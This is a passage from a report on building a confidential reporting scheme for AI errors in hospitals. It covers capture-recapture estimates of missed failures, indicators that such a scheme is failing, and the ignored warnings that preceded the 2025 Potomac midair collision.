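An overlap of only 10 makes the estimate imprecise. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper about computer-checked mathematics, gives Chapman's version of the formula, which is for small samples. It adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end, which gives 41 × 51 / 11 − 1 ≈ 189. The usual margin of error runs from about 110 to 270, so the scheme could be catching anywhere from 15% to 37% of failures. A larger audit would narrow the range.

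The calculation assumes that the auditors are equally likely to find a failure whether or not somebody has reported it. Choosing messages at random helps, but a well-meaning hospital could still bias the estimate. If staff pointed the auditors towards messages that had caused complaints, the overlap might rise from 10 to 20. The estimated total would then fall to 100, and the scheme would seem to catch 40% of failures although nothing had improved. If the hospital instead removed reported messages from the audit because it had already dealt with them, and the overlap fell to 4, the estimate would rise to 500.

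*Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of workplace deaths in Norway, warns that nobody can directly test whether sources are independent. For example, once the police and labour inspectors know about a death, the doctor who examines the body probably knows too, so the same deaths tend to appear in several registers. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three sources, because a third can help reveal dependence between the other two. The pilot could use patients' complaints as its third source.

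Even with three lists, an estimate can be wrong without any warning sign. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used three logs to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions were missing from all of them. In a live test that repeatedly interrupted the logging software, the 95% range contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs. But in a simulation where actions that one log could never show were a fifth more likely to be missing from the others, the range contained the true number only 19% of the time. The range was barely wider than before, so a user would have had no reason to doubt it.

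Random selection also does not help with failures that neither nurses nor auditors can recognise. The message about a swollen calf may look harmless to anyone who doesn't know that the patient has just had an operation. Suppose there were 300 such failures in addition to the 200. The three counts would still be 40, 50 and 10, giving the same estimate of 200, but the true total would be 500 and the scheme would have caught 8% of them. A failure that is hard for a nurse to see is usually hard for an auditor to see too, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate.

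Poor matching has the opposite effect. If the auditors fail to match 4 of the 10 failures that are on both lists, the estimate rises from 200 to 333. In one of Theodoro's simulations, the range contained the true number 95% of the time when unique codes linked the records, but only 40% of the time when the method matched actions by what they did. A confidential scheme deletes the names that would make matching easy. The hospital's software could instead attach a random number to every message, and the author could copy it into the report. The auditors would compare the numbers, pass on only the three totals and destroy their lists. The scheme would have to keep the numbers from the developer and hospital managers, because anyone with the logs could use the numbers to trace a report.

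### Cheaper measures

The audit would be too expensive to run every month, so the organisers also need figures they can collect from their ordinary work.

The share of near misses among the reports, including those that arrive through patient safety organisations, is worth comparing with the share in the audit. If 90% of the failures in the audit harmed nobody but 99% of the reports describe harmless failures, people are probably withholding the serious ones. A high share of near misses in the reports would not show this on its own, since most failures may well be harmless.

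The share of reports that the developer can reproduce shows whether the form and the analysts are collecting the right details. A figure close to 100% would be suspicious, because analysts might be discarding reports of rare errors, which are hard to reproduce.

The organisers should measure both the time until the developer releases a correction and the time until half of the affected hospitals have installed it. Faults that nobody has fixed must stay in the calculation. If a developer corrects 10 of 40 faults within a month and ignores the rest, the average time for the corrected faults looks excellent even though 30 remain unfixed.

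Repeat reporters are a good sign, because people who file again presumably did not regret their first report. If the scheme has deleted reporters' names, it can still count repeat reporters by asking on the form whether they have reported before. The number of hospitals that have filed at least one report also matters, because a few enthusiastic nurses could file most of the reports.

The scheme should have no breaches of confidence, but a short record without one is weak evidence that reports are safe. In the last row of the earlier table, a deployer would report only if the chance of exposure was below about 2%. The organisers would need roughly 150 reports without a breach to be 95% confident of meeting that standard (0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). Because some breaches go unnoticed, they could also hire a journalist to try to identify hospitals from the published warnings, which would reveal weaknesses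 before an outside journalist found them.

### Signs that a scheme is failing

| Failure | How it shows | What the organisers could do |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Few reports from hospitals where the audit finds many errors | Ask staff in confidence why they do not report |
| A flood of trivial reports | The backlog grows, but the number of useful warnings does not | Narrow the categories and sort reports automatically |
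| Reports filed only as insurance | Short accounts arrive just before the deadline or after somebody else has noticed the failure | Require enough detail to qualify for protection |
| Capture by members | Warnings about members' products are rarer, slower or vaguer than the underlying reports justify | Let an outsider compare the warnings with the reports |
| A leak | Reports fall suddenly and authors stop answering questions | Tell those affected, and stop taking reports until the weakness is gone |
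| Loss of funding | Analysts leave and reports take longer to process | Close in an orderly way while there is still money to delete the files |

Some of these signs have innocent explanations. Hospitals may file fewer reports because a new model makes fewer errors, which the audit would confirm. Reports that people file mainly to protect themselves can also contain useful lessons, and the FAA thinks people who file with NASA for this reason have become the exception as confidence in the system has grown.

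Capture by its members is the scheme's hardest failure to see from outside, because only the staff know which warnings they decided not to issue. NASA's *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* argues that a voluntary system cannot succeed without oversight and guidance from the community that uses it, so excluding members is not a solution. Members could advise on the reporting form and the categories while independent staff decided what to publish. SAFE, which is still a draft, would need a rule like this.

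Even a well-established system can face worries about funding. In May 2025 NASA invited comments on whether to continue collecting ASRS reports, as US law periodically requires. An article reprinted in JDA Aviation Technology Solutions' *These are the times for all good pilots* urged pilots to defend the system in case the government meant to close it, although its author thought this was probably not the plan. A new AI scheme would have no such loyal users. Support inside member organisations matters too. Multer and colleagues think a dedicated manager helped sustain confidential reporting at Metro-North, a commuter railroad in the north-eastern United States, while railroads elsewhere struggled with staff turnover and managers who took little responsibility for the programme.

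### The warnings before the 2025 Washington collision

A scheme can also receive good reports and fail because nobody acts on them. On 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and a regional jet run by PSA Airlines collided over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The jet was about to land on runway 33 at Reagan National Airport. The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the river, and was flying above the route's 200-foot limit. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) calculated that even a helicopter at 200 feet over the eastern shore would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal descent.

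Several organisations held evidence of the danger. The table covers close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport.

| Source | Who could see it | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | The airlines and an FAA data-sharing programme | 85 reports, February 2020 to October 2024 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | The FAA and the data-sharing programme | 26 reports, January 2011 to August 2023 |
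| Controllers' mandatory reports | The FAA and the data-sharing programme | 90 reports, March 2013 to March 2024 |
| NASA's ASRS | Anyone | 33 reports, 1988 to 2024 |
| The Army's near-miss system | The Army | No reports, October 2019 to February 2025 |
| Flight-tracking data | Mainly the FAA and the data-sharing programme | 15,214 encounters within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically, October 2021 to December 2024 |

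Adding up the reports would not give a reliable total, because the periods differ and several may describe the same event. The tracking figure of 15,214 also needs care, because it includes encounters in which the pilots could see each other and kept a safe distance. Only 85 were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, notes that early and later estimates of the number of encounters conflicted and that no standard definition existed.

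The lack of reports in the Army's file did not show that its flights were safe. Its pilots rarely used the reporting system, and helicopter crews often did not know that they had set off a collision alarm in an airliner. The Army did not analyse flight data from its helicopters either. After the accident, the FAA's tracking data showed that, over 13 months, 49% of helicopter flights on that stretch of Route 4 had exceeded the altitude limit at least once.

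By one common measure, the airport looked safer than average. Airliners there received 13.9 of the most serious collision alarms per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally. But the equipment does not give these alarms close to the ground, so the figure excluded the part of the approach where the aircraft collided. PSA's safety staff saw alarm data and their own pilots' reports but not the FAA's tracking data, and they did not identify an increased risk of hitting a helicopter.

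The airport's controllers did identify it. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in 2013, they formed a working group, which proposed moving Route 4 away from the approach to runway 33. One member recalled hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of security or the continuity of government. The NTSB could not obtain any record of the proposal or a reply. The group later asked the FAA to mark three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including the place where the aircraft would later collide. The FAA refused because its hotspots were for movements on the ground. It also could not produce records of the annual chart reviews its own rules required.

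The FAA's automated system for identifying risky encounters flagged 874 around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. The agency's reviewers classified none of them as a near collision. According to the NTSB, the reviewers looked mainly at whether anyone had broken the rules, but a helicopter and a jet could come dangerously close without either breaking them.

Important reports are easier to pick out after an accident. Airline pilots filed 16,116 voluntary reports related to the airport between February 2020 and October 2024, and only 85 concerned close calls with helicopters. But the FAA's own controllers had named the place and suggested a remedy, so this difficulty does not explain the agency's response to them. Some FAA staff told investigators that they feared retaliation for raising safety problems, but the tower's controllers felt comfortable using the voluntary system, so fear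 of reporting was not the main obstacle there. The NTSB included the FAA's failure to act on recommendations in the probable cause of the accident.

The case also offers some evidence that sharing information works. When one helicopter operator learned that its aircraft had been setting off alarms in airliners, it changed its procedures. The NTSB has recommended that the FAA promptly notify everyone involved in such events, define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of these encounters.

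An AI scheme should send each warning to a named person at the developer or supplier, with a date for a reply and a request for reasons if they decide not to act. It could not force a repair, but it could publish a list of unanswered warnings without naming the hospitals that reported the faults. The scheme should also let analysts appeal to someone more senior when a recipient rejects a warning for a procedural reason, as the FAA did with the hotspots. The FAA removed that stretch of Route 4 from its charts six weeks after the collision, more than 11 years after its controllers first proposed moving it.
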